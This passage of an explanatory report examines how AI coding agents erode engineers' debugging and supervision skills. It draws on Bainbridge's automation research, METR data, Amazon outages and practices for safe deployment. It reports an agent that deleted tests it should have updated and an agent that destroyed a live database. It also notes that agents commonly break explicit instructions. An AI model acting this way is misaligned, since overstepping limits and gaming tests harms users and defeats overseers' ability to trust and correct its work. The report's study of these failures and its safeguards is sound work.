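| I step through code with a debugger | 3.92 | 2.69 |
| I have control over the design | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| I talk through technical problems with colleagues | 4.00 | 3.06 |
| I lose track of what a piece of code is supposed to do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| I find and fix bugs | 4.15 | 4.04 |

A debugger runs a program one line at a time so that the programmer can see where it goes wrong. The respondents said they used debuggers much less with AI but fixed bugs about as much, presumably because the agent now does part of the tracing. Less practice can lead to skill loss, but the survey didn't test whether anyone had become worse at finding a fault unaided. Someone who used a debugger every day for ten years may still be good at it after a year away.

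The statement about losing track of code is more about knowledge of a system than about skill. Conversations with colleagues also dropped, as did reviews of other people's code, though by less. Together, these findings suggest that engineers have less of the everyday contact that teaches them how a system works.

Programmers with at least five years' experience reported larger changes than the rest. This may be because they had more experience of working without AI to compare with, as 12 of the 14 less experienced respondents had programmed without it for two years or less. The sample is small, and people with strong feelings about AI may be overrepresented because most respondents volunteered through programming forums, blogs and a university mailing list. Respondents also rated their work without AI partly from memory.

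### What engineers learn from incidents

Palcuie, the Anthropic reliability engineer, also described what he calls the learning problem in his QCon talk. Suppose Claude finds the fault after an outage and suggests returning to the previous software version. The engineer approves, and the service recovers. Palcuie asks what the engineer has learned.

He thinks senior engineers handle incidents well because they have suffered through earlier ones, and he worries that their skills will decline once they no longer see how their own actions affect a system. He also thinks they will lose a motive to fix the causes of incidents. Companies put a small team on call for an important system, instead of rotating the duty among a hundred engineers who would each serve once a year, because people who are woken up repeatedly prioritize fixing the cause. If an agent handles the 3 a.m. call, the engineer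 may not fix the cause.

When an AI agent handles the easier incidents, junior engineers lose practice at tasks such as undoing a release while everyone waits, so their first real test may be an outage that the agent can't fix. In a hypothetical team, five engineers share 100 incidents a year, so each handles 18 routine ones and two hard ones. If an agent took over the routine ones, a new engineer would need ten years to handle as many incidents as a predecessor handled in one, and all of them would be hard.

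Palcuie describes another way of learning the system that engineers have lost. After an incident, he used to assign the report to a less experienced engineer who had played a small part in it, which forced that engineer to learn how the pieces of the system fitted together. Claude now drafts these reports, which were a chore. The new colleague who used Claude to find a faulty line of code before he did similarly skipped the kind of reading that taught Palcuie the system.

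Palcuie says he has no answer to this and offers no data, though he learned to recognize a lost cache through repeated outages. Kalache (2026), a former LinkedIn reliability engineer, has the same worry and predicts in the essay *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* that the average time to resolve an incident will fall while the time for complex incidents will rise sharply. Any company that records incidents by difficulty could check this. Kalache takes the general argument from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on automation, in which operators remain responsible for abnormal cases but no longer get practice from the routine ones.

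### Asking for explanations

Five of Shen and Tamkin's participants had the AI write code and also asked it to explain, and they scored at least as well on average as people who coded by hand. They took about four and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, a little under a quarter more time. That is little extra time for an engineer who will work with a library for years, if the questions caused the learning. A simple test would be to tell a random half of the AI users to ask for an explanation before moving on, and let the rest work as they like.

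An AI's explanation comes from the same model as its work, so when the diagnosis is wrong, the explanation will usually be wrong too, and just as fluent. Trio's small tasks didn't expose this weakness. A new engineer who asked Claude to explain the lost-cache chart would have received a clear but wrong explanation of why to add servers. The engineer would have a better chance of learning the real cause by asking which evidence would contradict the diagnosis, or by checking the explanation against the system's records.

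### Attempting the problem first

The largest of Shen and Tamkin's successful groups wrote their own code and asked the AI only about concepts. This group was also the second fastest overall, after the people who delegated everything. In the puzzle experiment, people who worked alone for longer before asking for help tended to improve more, while the number of requests was unrelated to improvement. Wu, Belem and colleagues suggest that AI tools could encourage users to try first, delay their help or give partial hints.

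The comparison between the expensive and cheap help buttons is the closest thing to a randomised test of this idea. People who had to pay more asked for help about half as often (an average of 3.3 requests, compared with 6.7), and at the end they were as quick as people who had practised with no help. The number of requests varied so much between people that the difference between the groups is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain why people given cheap help were slower at the end. A small obstacle to getting help may be enough to protect learning, though this test covered only an hour of puzzles.

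In engineering, the equivalent is to write down a diagnosis before reading the agent's. The shop's engineer could note that the complaints came in clusters and that something slow might be involved, then let the agent investigate. This takes a few minutes and lets the engineer compare the two diagnoses and notice any disagreement before any code changes. Palcuie still reads logs by hand while colleagues use Claude, though he says he doesn't know why.

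### Drills without AI

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation, and separate records of how well people perform with and without it. Separate records matter because combined results can stay good while people's ability to work without the AI falls.

The Polish study raises doubt about whether doing some work without AI is enough to preserve skill. After the software arrived, the doctors still did some examinations without it, about 34 each over the three months analysed. If their detection really fell, this unassisted work didn't prevent it. Drills followed by a review of what the doctor missed might work better, but that is a guess.

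A ban on AI is also hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After the researchers issued stricter warnings, about 25% still did. They solved the problem by switching to another recruitment platform and checking screen recordings, but few engineering teams would accept having their screen recordings checked routinely.

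Kalache prefers simulated incidents. Rootly, the incident-management company where Kalache works, built one with Uptime Labs in which an engineer takes charge of an outage at an imaginary online shop. The engineer investigates with monitoring tools while AI plays colleagues, including a chief executive and customer support, who send messages. This lets engineers practice under pressure without putting real customers at risk. Kalache does not report measuring whether it makes them better at real incidents, and Rootly has a commercial interest in the answer.

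A generic simulation can train general skill, but it can't teach engineers the details of their own system, such as that their server repeats a payment request after five seconds. A team could come closer to teaching these details by replaying its own past outages, giving a newer engineer the charts from the day without the agent's explanation. The lost-cache chart would make a good exercise because the obvious answer is wrong and the team already knows the right one.

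The way Palcuie's team writes incident reports also keeps engineers familiar with their system. The team tells Claude to leave a marked gap wherever it is unsure, and doesn't treat a report as official until an engineer has filled every gap. The aim is accurate reports, but whoever fills the gaps also has to find out how the system behaved. If a senior engineer who already knows the answers fills them, the report improves but junior engineers learn nothing new.

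### Agents designed to teach

Anthropic names Claude Code's Learning and Explanatory modes and ChatGPT's Study Mode as examples of AI product settings meant for learning. Anthropic's Trio trial didn't use these settings, so the scores of people who asked good questions on their own aren't evidence that a setting can get the same result from people who wouldn't have asked.

After an incident, an agent can also tutor engineers by going back over the steps it took, the signals it examined and the evidence for its diagnosis. Kalache thinks this is useful but no substitute for practice, since people don't learn tennis by watching Serena Williams. Before joining Rootly, Kalache co-founded a software engineering school that taught through projects. When Dropbox complained that graduates it had hired were weak at troubleshooting, Kalache gave students broken systems to diagnose and repair. An agent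 could set similar exercises from a company's own code, for instance by introducing a known fault into a test copy and giving hints only after the engineer has proposed a cause.

Testing such an agent would take an ordinary trial with a longer follow-up. Developers new to a library would work for several weeks with either a normal agent or one in teaching mode, then debug unfamiliar code without AI a month later. The trial should also record how many developers turn teaching mode off when a deadline approaches.

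## Does automation wear away the skill needed to supervise it?

Few researchers have measured skill loss among engineers, so people who worry about it mostly rely on an argument with four premises:

1. Some engineering problems will still need an expert to redirect the AI.
2. Redirecting the AI on those problems takes skill that people keep up by practising.
3. AI takes over the work that gave them the practice.
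4. Nothing else replaces that practice.

If all four premises hold, engineers lose the ability to redirect AI while the need for it remains. That conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true. Any of them could hold today but not in three years, or for a payment system but not for a web page.

### Operators who only watch

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating industrial plants could wear away the skill needed to supervise them. When designers saw human operators as unreliable, they automated whatever they could and left the operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These tasks often included watching the plant and taking over when something went wrong.

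Taking over is hard for someone who has mostly been watching. An experienced operator changes a plant's output in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings back and forth around the target. This physical skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Even an operator who has kept the skill and knowledge needs time to find out what the plant is currently doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over from a failed automatic system doesn't get that time, and the plant is probably already behaving strangely.

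Bainbridge also reported a concern that the damage would take a generation to appear. Former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of the early 1980s. The plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. Software may be in a similar position. Nearly all the senior engineers who supervise agents in 2026 learned to program before agents existed, so a company could have good supervision for years without training anyone to replace them.

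The paper reasons from earlier studies and doesn't measure how quickly anyone's skills declined. Plants also differ from software in that operators must respond while a chemical reaction continues, whereas engineers can often leave a bug until the morning. But Bainbridge's conclusion about training applies equally to both. Frequent alarms give operators practice during their normal work, so the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, "may need the greatest investment in human operator training".

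### What Anthropic's engineers said

Anthropic found a version of this problem among its own staff and called it the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude effectively requires supervising it, which takes coding skills that people may lose by relying on Claude too much.

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code in February and August 2025. Respondents used Claude in 59% of their daily work on average, but more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to it.

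Several engineers described learning less about the systems they worked on. An engineer who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of documentation and code that turns out to be irrelevant to the problem but teaches them about the system. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer misses that learning. One engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool and could answer colleagues' questions from memory, but now had to ask the AI. A security engineer recalled a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind a very talented junior engineer might propose, and that only someone with experience would have recognised as dangerous.

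Other engineers were not worried, but their reasons conflict. One said AI had sped up their learning by letting them test more ideas, implying that AI does not take practice away. Another admitted that their skills were fading but thought they could recover them if necessary. A third thought they had lost only unimportant skills, such as making charts. A fourth objected that "getting rusty" assumes coding will one day go back to how it was before AI, in effect denying that anyone will need the old skills.

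These are opinions from employees of the company that makes Claude, and the survey was not anonymous. About half the respondents answered posts on internal message channels. The rest came from 207 people contacted directly, of whom 31% replied. People with strong views were probably more likely to take part. Anthropic didn't test anyone's ability to work without Claude, and an engineer whose judgment had slipped might not know it, so self-reports are especially weak evidence on this question.

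### How much longer agents will need experts

Evidence against the first premise comes from the same company. In the staff transcripts, the average number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1 between February and August 2025, and the longest run of actions Claude took without input grew from about 10 to 21. Anthropic's later study of agent autonomy, which used a different measure, found that interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled.

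If engineers were stepping in less only because they were less attentive, one would expect success rates to fall, so the two results together are decent evidence that the need for intervention per session went down. The need per engineer may not have gone down, because an engineer may now run more sessions. Someone who ran ten sessions a week at the old rate would have stepped in 54 times, and someone who ran 20 at the new rate would step in 66 times.

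Agents can also handle longer tasks. METR measures this with the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that an agent should complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In 2026 AI also proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so no expert is needed to find mistakes in it.

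Succeeding half the time is a low standard for a payment system. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis of METR's earlier data in which success falls off exponentially as tasks get longer, as it would if an agent ran the same risk of failure in every hour of work. That gives:

Chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ time horizon)

An agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of nearly nine hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach 99% reliability on eight-hour tasks in about 16 months, or early 2028. A company that gave its agents a hundred such tasks a day would still have about one failure a day.

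Real engineering work will probably take longer to reach that point. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks it measures are self-contained and have success criteria that software can check. The people who set the human times knew little about the projects beforehand, so an eight-hour horizon means work that would take a new hire eight hours. An engineer who knew the system might need far less time. Agents also do much worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

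According to the writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, figures from inside AI companies show that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. The OpenAI figure is approximate because it includes Naam's own upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

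The 80% time horizon is surprisingly short, given that OpenAI's agents finished nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours. If failures accumulated steadily with each hour of work, the same agents should complete 80% of tasks lasting a little under an hour. Some failures therefore probably have little to do with a task's length. An agent that lacks a crucial fact about a system can go wrong in the first minute, and a longer time horizon won't give it that fact.

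Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Newsroom America reports similar results from METR. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations they scored useful.

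Much of engineering falls between these extremes. In the online shop, a computer could check the repair to the "Pay" button but not the diagnosis behind it. So the first premise is becoming false for well-specified tasks but remains true where someone has to decide what the problem is. That may change too. The Indian Express reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic found people still in control of its research, but also found "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would matter more soon.

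### Whether competence, or another AI, is enough

The second premise is that redirection takes an expert. Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions suggests that working competence provides most of the benefit. If so, an expert could lose a good deal of skill before the results suffered. The security engineer's example casts doubt on this, since a merely competent user might have accepted Claude's dangerous solution. Still, the premise is weaker for experienced engineers, who can lose some skill and remain competent, than for newcomers, who may never become competent.

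A company could also have a second AI system check the first. Bainbridge considered a version of this for industrial plants. Nobody can effectively watch a quiet display for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to monitor it. But if the alarm has been reliable for a long time, operators won't notice when it stops working. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

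AI reviewers are more useful than that comparison suggests. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the best AI reviewer found about 64% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. But the errors that reach a person are those two AI systems have already overlooked. A second agent shown the chart of the lost cache at Anthropic might well recommend more servers too. With AI checking, people therefore intervene less often, but the remaining cases are harder and they get less practice between them.

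Bainbridge also pointed out that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for overruling it. An engineer who supervises an agent with better judgment than their own would be in the same position, and preserving the engineer's skill wouldn't help much. The engineer would have to rely on independent evidence, such as a trial on a small number of customers.

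### Directing agents as practice

Supervising agents may itself give engineers practice in the skill they need. Bainbridge held that people develop working knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and getting feedback on whether it worked. An engineer does both by telling an agent that the server is causing the double charges, then seeing whether a test of slow replies confirms it. Because the agent writes the code, the engineer might test five diagnoses in the time that one used to take.

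Earlier tools also give some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies that found calculators improved students' arithmetic and problem-solving. But a student with a calculator still decides what to calculate, whereas an AI agent also proposes the diagnosis. This difference may make AI an exception to the earlier pattern, though Margondai and colleagues treat that as a hypothesis with limited support.

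Whether stepping in maintains an engineer's skill depends largely on what the intervention involves. Telling an agent to leave the refund code alone, or giving it a missing password, exercises very little diagnostic skill. In *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, Allspaw (2026) imagines how AI might affect skill in teams that respond to outages. In these scenarios, experienced engineers learn to treat the agent as a source of ideas and compare its answers with what they know of the system. Engineers who have always had the agent never build that knowledge, and accept its answer as their diagnosis. The company rewards fast recovery and doesn't count checking the agent as work, so even the experienced engineers have to find time for it themselves. The scenarios illustrate a pattern from research on automation, but they aren't evidence of how often it happens.

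Some of the Anthropic engineers thought the change resembled the move to higher-level programming languages, which manage a computer's memory automatically. One noted that most programmers lost a deep understanding of memory as a result. Software kept working despite that loss, I assume because the languages rarely get memory wrong and a few specialists still understand it.

Agents make mistakes far more often than that, so relying on a few specialists would be riskier. For now, AI does much of the fault tracing that engineers used to do by hand, so they get less practice at it, but they still get plenty of practice setting goals and judging results.

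### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots have long had to supervise an automatic system and take over when it fails. Margondai and colleagues summarise 2014 research by Casner and others, which found that pilots who fly with automation largely keep their manual flying skills. However, their minds wander more, and they become worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

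This only partly supports Bainbridge, who expected both physical and mental skills to fade. It is bad news for engineers, because redirecting an agent depends almost entirely on the skills that declined. If the comparison with pilots holds, occasionally writing a function by hand is like practising manual flying, which was not the main problem. Diagnosing a fault before asking the agent would be better practice.

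Aviation also shows that simulators can replace lost practice, since airline pilots train in them regularly. Bainbridge recommended either a short period of hands-on control in every shift or time in a simulator. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but an operator who has to recognise a fault from changes over time needs one that reproduces those changes. No simulator can include faults that nobody has thought of, so for extreme situations Bainbridge wanted training to focus on general strategies rather than set responses to particular faults.

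People sometimes practice on their own initiative. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators switched to manual control on the night shift unless managers were present. One Anthropic engineer solves some problems without Claude to maintain their skills.

The fourth premise therefore does not have to be true. It may be true of many software companies today, because the kind of drills that Kalache and others recommend are voluntary and compete with paid work. Simulators are also harder to build for software teams than for airlines. Many pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so one simulator serves them all, but each company's software is different and changes every week.

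### When the AI service itself goes down

An outage of the AI service is the hardest case for people who think the old skills are unnecessary. Suppose that during one, an online shop's payment company slows down and customers start paying twice. The engineer on call understands how a slow reply leads to a double charge. But agents have been editing the payment code for two years, and the engineer no longer remembers which file sets how long the server waits for a reply, or how to search the payment records without an agent.

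Bainbridge anticipated a similar problem, warning that operators who are highly practised with computer displays could lose them in an emergency. She passed on a suggestion to wire the most important readings directly to the control panel and use the computer for detail. The shop could keep a plain chart of duplicate payments and a written page on how to turn off the repeat requests, both usable without AI.

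The engineer who expected to recover lost skills if necessary may be right if the return to manual work is permanent, since there would be weeks to relearn them. But an outage might last only an afternoon, which is probably too little time.

How much this matters depends on how often a serious incident coincides with an AI outage. If the AI service were down 0.5% of the time, about 44 hours a year, and the shop had 20 serious incidents a year, an incident would begin during an outage about once in ten years. That assumes the failures are unrelated, but if the shop and the AI service rent computers from the same company, one fault there could disable both. The link is even closer for engineers who run an AI service, such as Palcuie's team at Anthropic, because the tool they investigate with may be the service that has failed.

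Companies have cheaper protections against an AI outage than keeping everyone in practice. They can pay for a second AI provider or run a smaller model on their own machines. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping a process is simple and inexpensive, and the shop could likewise suspend card payments until help was available, though it would lose some sales. A hospital's records system or a power grid can't stop so easily, so the case for having engineers who can work unaided is strong there. Better AI doesn't weaken that case, because even a perfect agent is no use during an outage.

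### Which premise fails first

The need for expert redirection will probably disappear first from well-specified tasks, where METR's trend suggests this will take one to three years. Nobody has a comparable trend for open-ended engineering, so a forecast there would be a guess. The need for unaided work during outages will continue indefinitely.

Skill will also decline at different speeds. Engineers who spent ten years debugging by hand have skill in reserve, and some of them will still be working in the 2040s. If agents learn to handle open-ended problems by 2030, those engineers may be able to supervise them until then, even if they get somewhat rusty. If it takes until 2040, companies will depend on people who started work after agents arrived, and the argument applies fully to them unless they have had other practice.

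Employers can therefore do the most about the fourth premise. Practice has to start years before a shortage appears, because learning to diagnose faults takes a long time, and a company that waits for evidence of decline may find that the engineers who could have taught the others have left. Practice will also look least worthwhile when agents are doing well and incidents are rare, which is when Bainbridge thought operators needed the most training.

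## Practices for putting AI-assisted work into production

In December 2025, a tool that customers of Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, use to track their spending failed in one region. According to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*, the Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and followed changes that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make. Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was user error. It said someone had misconfigured a role, the set of permissions an account works with, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It called the event "extremely limited" but made peer review mandatory for access to production. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, and quoted a senior employee who had called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

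In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, including one in which customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays the Financial Times' finding that a document for the next operations meeting had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that the line was removed before the meeting. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the newspaper also reported a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for every AI-assisted change.

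Amazon disputes much of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code, and that it introduced no new approval requirement. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error spread further than they should have. Amazon concludes that the cause was "unrelated to AI", although by its own account the error began with the AI's advice. An engineer who acts on a wrong diagnosis can cause the same outage as an agent that acts on it directly.

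It is therefore uncertain whether the sign-off rule ever took effect. Amazon also told Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, that the rule did not exist. There is better evidence that Amazon temporarily tightened its release process. In internal documents seen by reporters, the company promised "controlled friction" for changes to its most important retail systems. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* gave the number of those systems as about 335 and the length of the measures as 90 days. In November, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported that the company had revised its role guidelines for engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use.

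### What a senior engineer's signature can catch

If the rule had existed, a senior engineer who knew the wiki was out of date could have stopped the change that followed its advice, but only if the junior engineer had asked. Someone who makes a change by hand after reading an AI tool's answer may not think of the change as AI-assisted. The rule would have done little about the December outage, because the fault lay in an account's permissions, which a reviewer reading code would not have seen. Mandatory peer review for production access would better address that failure.

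Sign-off works best for catching plausible code that rests on a wrong belief about the system. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), David Loker, a vice president at the code-review company CodeRabbit, describes such a case, in which an AI assistant wrote code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review but would have taken down the company's database. Catching such errors takes domain expertise, and a senior engineer from another team may know less about a system than the junior engineer who works on it every day. Half the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

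The rule as reported also exempted senior engineers' own changes. Nolan cites a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly in which senior engineers shipped nearly 2.5 times as much AI-generated code as junior ones. Senior engineers may be better at catching mistakes, but the rule would have exempted the people who ship the most AI-generated code per person from the extra check.

The time each senior spends on sign-off depends on how many seniors there are. Suppose a team has two seniors and eight junior and mid-level engineers, and each of the eight produces 44 changes a month, the rate He and colleagues found at the firm that told its engineers to double their output. Each senior then has to sign off about eight changes a working day, which takes nearly three hours at 20 minutes per change. At the firm's earlier rate of 21 changes a month, it would take 80 minutes. If one senior leaves,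 the other needs more than five and a half hours a day at the higher rate, which leaves little time for other work, including the design work that prevents faults.

Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January. Engineers told the Financial Times that they were handling more urgent incidents as a result, which Amazon disputed. One employee, quoted in PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code*, called the workload "untenable". A tired reviewer with a long queue is likely to catch a smaller share of errors, so requiring a few people to review every change can make review less effective. If the two senior engineers in the example signed off only the one change in ten that touched payments or customer records, each would have less than one a day and could spend an hour on it.

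### Matching freedom to stakes and reversibility

A team can apply that idea to everything an agent does by asking how much harm a mistake would cause and how hard it would be to undo. The online shop might sort its work like this:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm** | Rewording a help page: the agent finishes alone and someone samples the results | Clearing out old test logs: the agent lists what it will delete and waits for approval |
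| **Serious harm** | Changing how long the server waits for a payment: an engineer agrees the diagnosis and plan, then releases the change in stages | Deleting payment records: the agent prepares the command and a person who knows the system runs it |

Most developers do not seem to work this way. Wu and colleagues found that autonomy depends far more on the developer than on the activity, which suggests that habit matters more than stakes. They note one possible reason, which is that many tools set permissions for a whole session or project instead of for each kind of work. Developers who gave agents more freedom did not use more safeguards. The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved most types of action without close review more often than other developers. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree in advance which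 actions may go ahead, which need approval and who checks the effects.

Such an agreement offers little protection if it exists only as an instruction to the agent, because breaking explicit instructions was the most common failure in the logs of real coding sessions. *Hedwig* therefore separates hard limits, which ordinary software enforces regardless of what the model writes, from softer guidance, which the model receives as text. For example, "never write to the production settings" should be a hard limit, while "reuse existing code where possible" can be guidance.

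A small test compared Claude Code, given written instructions, with Hedwig, which scores each proposed action from the developer's past approvals and denials. For an imaginary cautious developer who wanted to approve changes to the public parts of a program, another Claude model judged that four of the 11 edits needed a check-in. Claude Code asked about two of them, while Hedwig paused for all four and for two others that did not need it. With an imaginary permissive developer, Hedwig interrupted unnecessarily four times and Claude Code never did. The test illustrates the difference but does not measure it, because it was a single run on routine tasks and Hedwig started with a simulated history. Hedwig's score also does not account for whether an action is reversible.

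### Check-ins at chosen points

When an engineer approves each command, the work can still head the wrong way even though every step is safe. Check-ins address this by having the agent stop at points the engineer has chosen and wait for an answer about the direction of the work.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical or security-sensitive code or anything in production, and 57% wanted it to pause when their instructions were unclear. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task, 66% wanted it to pause for unclear instructions, compared with 40% of the others. Developers who had stepped in because an agent changed too much were more likely to want it to pause when it departed from the agreed plan. In a separate study of 48 people that *Hedwig* cites, 81% preferred checkpoints along the way to a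 single confirmation at the end.

These figures describe what people want, and nobody has yet shown that check-ins at these points reduce faults. A pause also helps only if it gives the engineer something to judge. If the shop's agent had stopped and asked, "May I fix the Pay button?", a busy engineer would probably have agreed. The engineer would have been more likely to spot the error if the agent had given its diagnosis, its evidence and what it had not looked at, such as the times of the complaints.

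Wu and colleagues suggest that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start, when either is easiest to correct. That would not have been enough for the shop, because the goal was clear and the diagnosis came later.

### Bounded, observable and reversible work

Wu and colleagues also asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. In 66% of the 175 usable answers, developers asked for reliability, and in 59% they asked for at least one of firm limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing, and a way to undo its actions. One respondent summed up these last three as work that is "bounded, observable and reversible", and would give an agent broad freedom if it were hard for the agent to "create a large, silent failure".

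Nolan reports an incident that shows what each property is for. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a new website. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation couldn't tell the live site from duplicates that were safe to delete, and the agent destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He later wrote that letting the agent make and carry out the changes from start to finish had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion.

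A bounded agent would have used an account that could not delete the live database, so the confusion about which copy was real would have caused only an error message. An observable agent would have listed what it was about to delete, and someone might have noticed the name of the course database. A recent backup that Grigorev could restore without help would have made the deletion reversible. Each safeguard protects against a mistake that the others might miss. For example, listing planned deletions doesn't help if nobody reads the list, and an account's permissions can be set too wide, as with the role behind Amazon's December outage.

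There is some evidence that a concrete list helps. Developers who inspected the changed lines of code were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without scrutiny, such as destructive commands or changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues think the changed lines may have given them something specific to check, though careful developers may simply be more likely to both inspect code and scrutinize risky actions. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions. Without a log, a team that finds a database table missing may be unable to tell whether an agent deleted it.

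### Tests the agent did not write

An agent that writes both the code and the tests can base both on the same wrong diagnosis, as the shop's agent did when it tested the "Pay" button. To avoid this, someone who has not seen the agent's solution writes independent tests from the requirement ("an order is charged once, whatever goes wrong"), covering situations that might violate it, including a slow reply from the payment company. The team lets the agent run these tests but not change them, which also prevents the problem in the Rust translation project, where an agent deleted tests it should have updated.

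The person writing the tests needs to know how the system fails, so this practice also depends on domain expertise. A second agent can at best partly replace that person, because it may overlook the same situations as the first. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 21% of developers relied on a colleague to help review agent-written code and 12% on another AI tool.

Even good tests cover only the behaviour they describe. Nolan cites a METR study in which human reviewers would have rejected, for inadequate quality, half of the AI solutions that passed a prominent coding benchmark. Someone therefore still has to read the code if the team expects to maintain it.

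### Staged release and rollback

Some faults will get through every check before release. In a staged release, the team gives the new version to a small share of users, compares the errors they encounter with everyone else's, and increases the share only if nothing looks wrong. Otherwise, the team rolls back, returning those users to the previous version. This limits how many people a fault can reach. Amazon says its systems lacked this kind of limit in March.

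Small stages are good at catching common faults and poor at catching rare ones. Suppose the shop takes 10,000 orders a day and a new fault affects one order in 2,000. The chance of seeing it at least once is:

Chance of seeing the fault = 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^(number of orders in the stage)

| Stage | Orders | Chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of orders for a day | 100 | 5% |
| 1% of orders for a week | 700 | 30% |
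| 10% of orders for a day | 1,000 | 39% |
| All orders for a day | 10,000 | 99% |

The formula assumes that the fault occurs at random, but many faults occur only under particular conditions. A one-day stage on a quiet day would miss a double charge that happens only when the payment company is slow. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a real case. In July 2026, Microsoft changed the servers in front of its office software in a way that made them lock up under a certain type of load. That load first occurred more than three months later, in November, and Outlook was down for most of a day. Microsoft said AI agents were not involved, so this is a limit of staged release in general. A team can reduce the problem by creating such conditions deliberately or by keeping a stage open until they have occurred.

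Rollback is also useful for diagnosis. If the agent identifies a recent release as a possible cause and rolling back is easy, Palcuie advises doing it at once and checking whether the errors fall. This is quicker than arguing about the cause, but the result can mislead. In a lost-cache outage, errors fall on their own once the servers catch up with the repeated work, so a rollback at that moment would seem to have fixed the problem.

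### Palcuie's recipes for incidents

Palcuie's talk describes five ways to use an agent during and after an outage, which he and his colleagues at Anthropic developed over about a year of trial and error. They have the agent collect evidence and a person interpret it.

When an alert fires, Palcuie gives Claude the query that triggered it and asks it to be curious, splitting the errors by region or type and comparing them with last week's traffic. If Claude starts right away, an overview is ready when the on-call engineer wakes and reaches a computer five or ten minutes later. Palcuie also has Claude trace a single failed request through every system it touched, using the identifier they all record. The timeline might show that a request seemed to fail at the entry point but had waited too long for a server further back. He says he sometimes has to verify what Claude reports.

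Another method is to ask what changed just before the trouble began. Anthropic keeps a selected list of significant releases and settings changes, and Claude can search it for the relevant hour and investigate the changes it finds. Palcuie has to restrain Claude because it tends to announce a single root cause when it has found, say, three possible ones.

The incident reports in which Claude leaves marked gaps for people to fill are also one of the five recipes, and they are useful beyond a single outage. Palcuie has seen unchecked documents spread through a company until people lose track of what is true, and an agent that learns from those documents repeats their mistakes. The outdated wiki at Amazon did similar damage. But marked gaps help only where the model detects its own uncertainty, and in the lost-cache case Claude gave the same wrong answer every time Palcuie asked.

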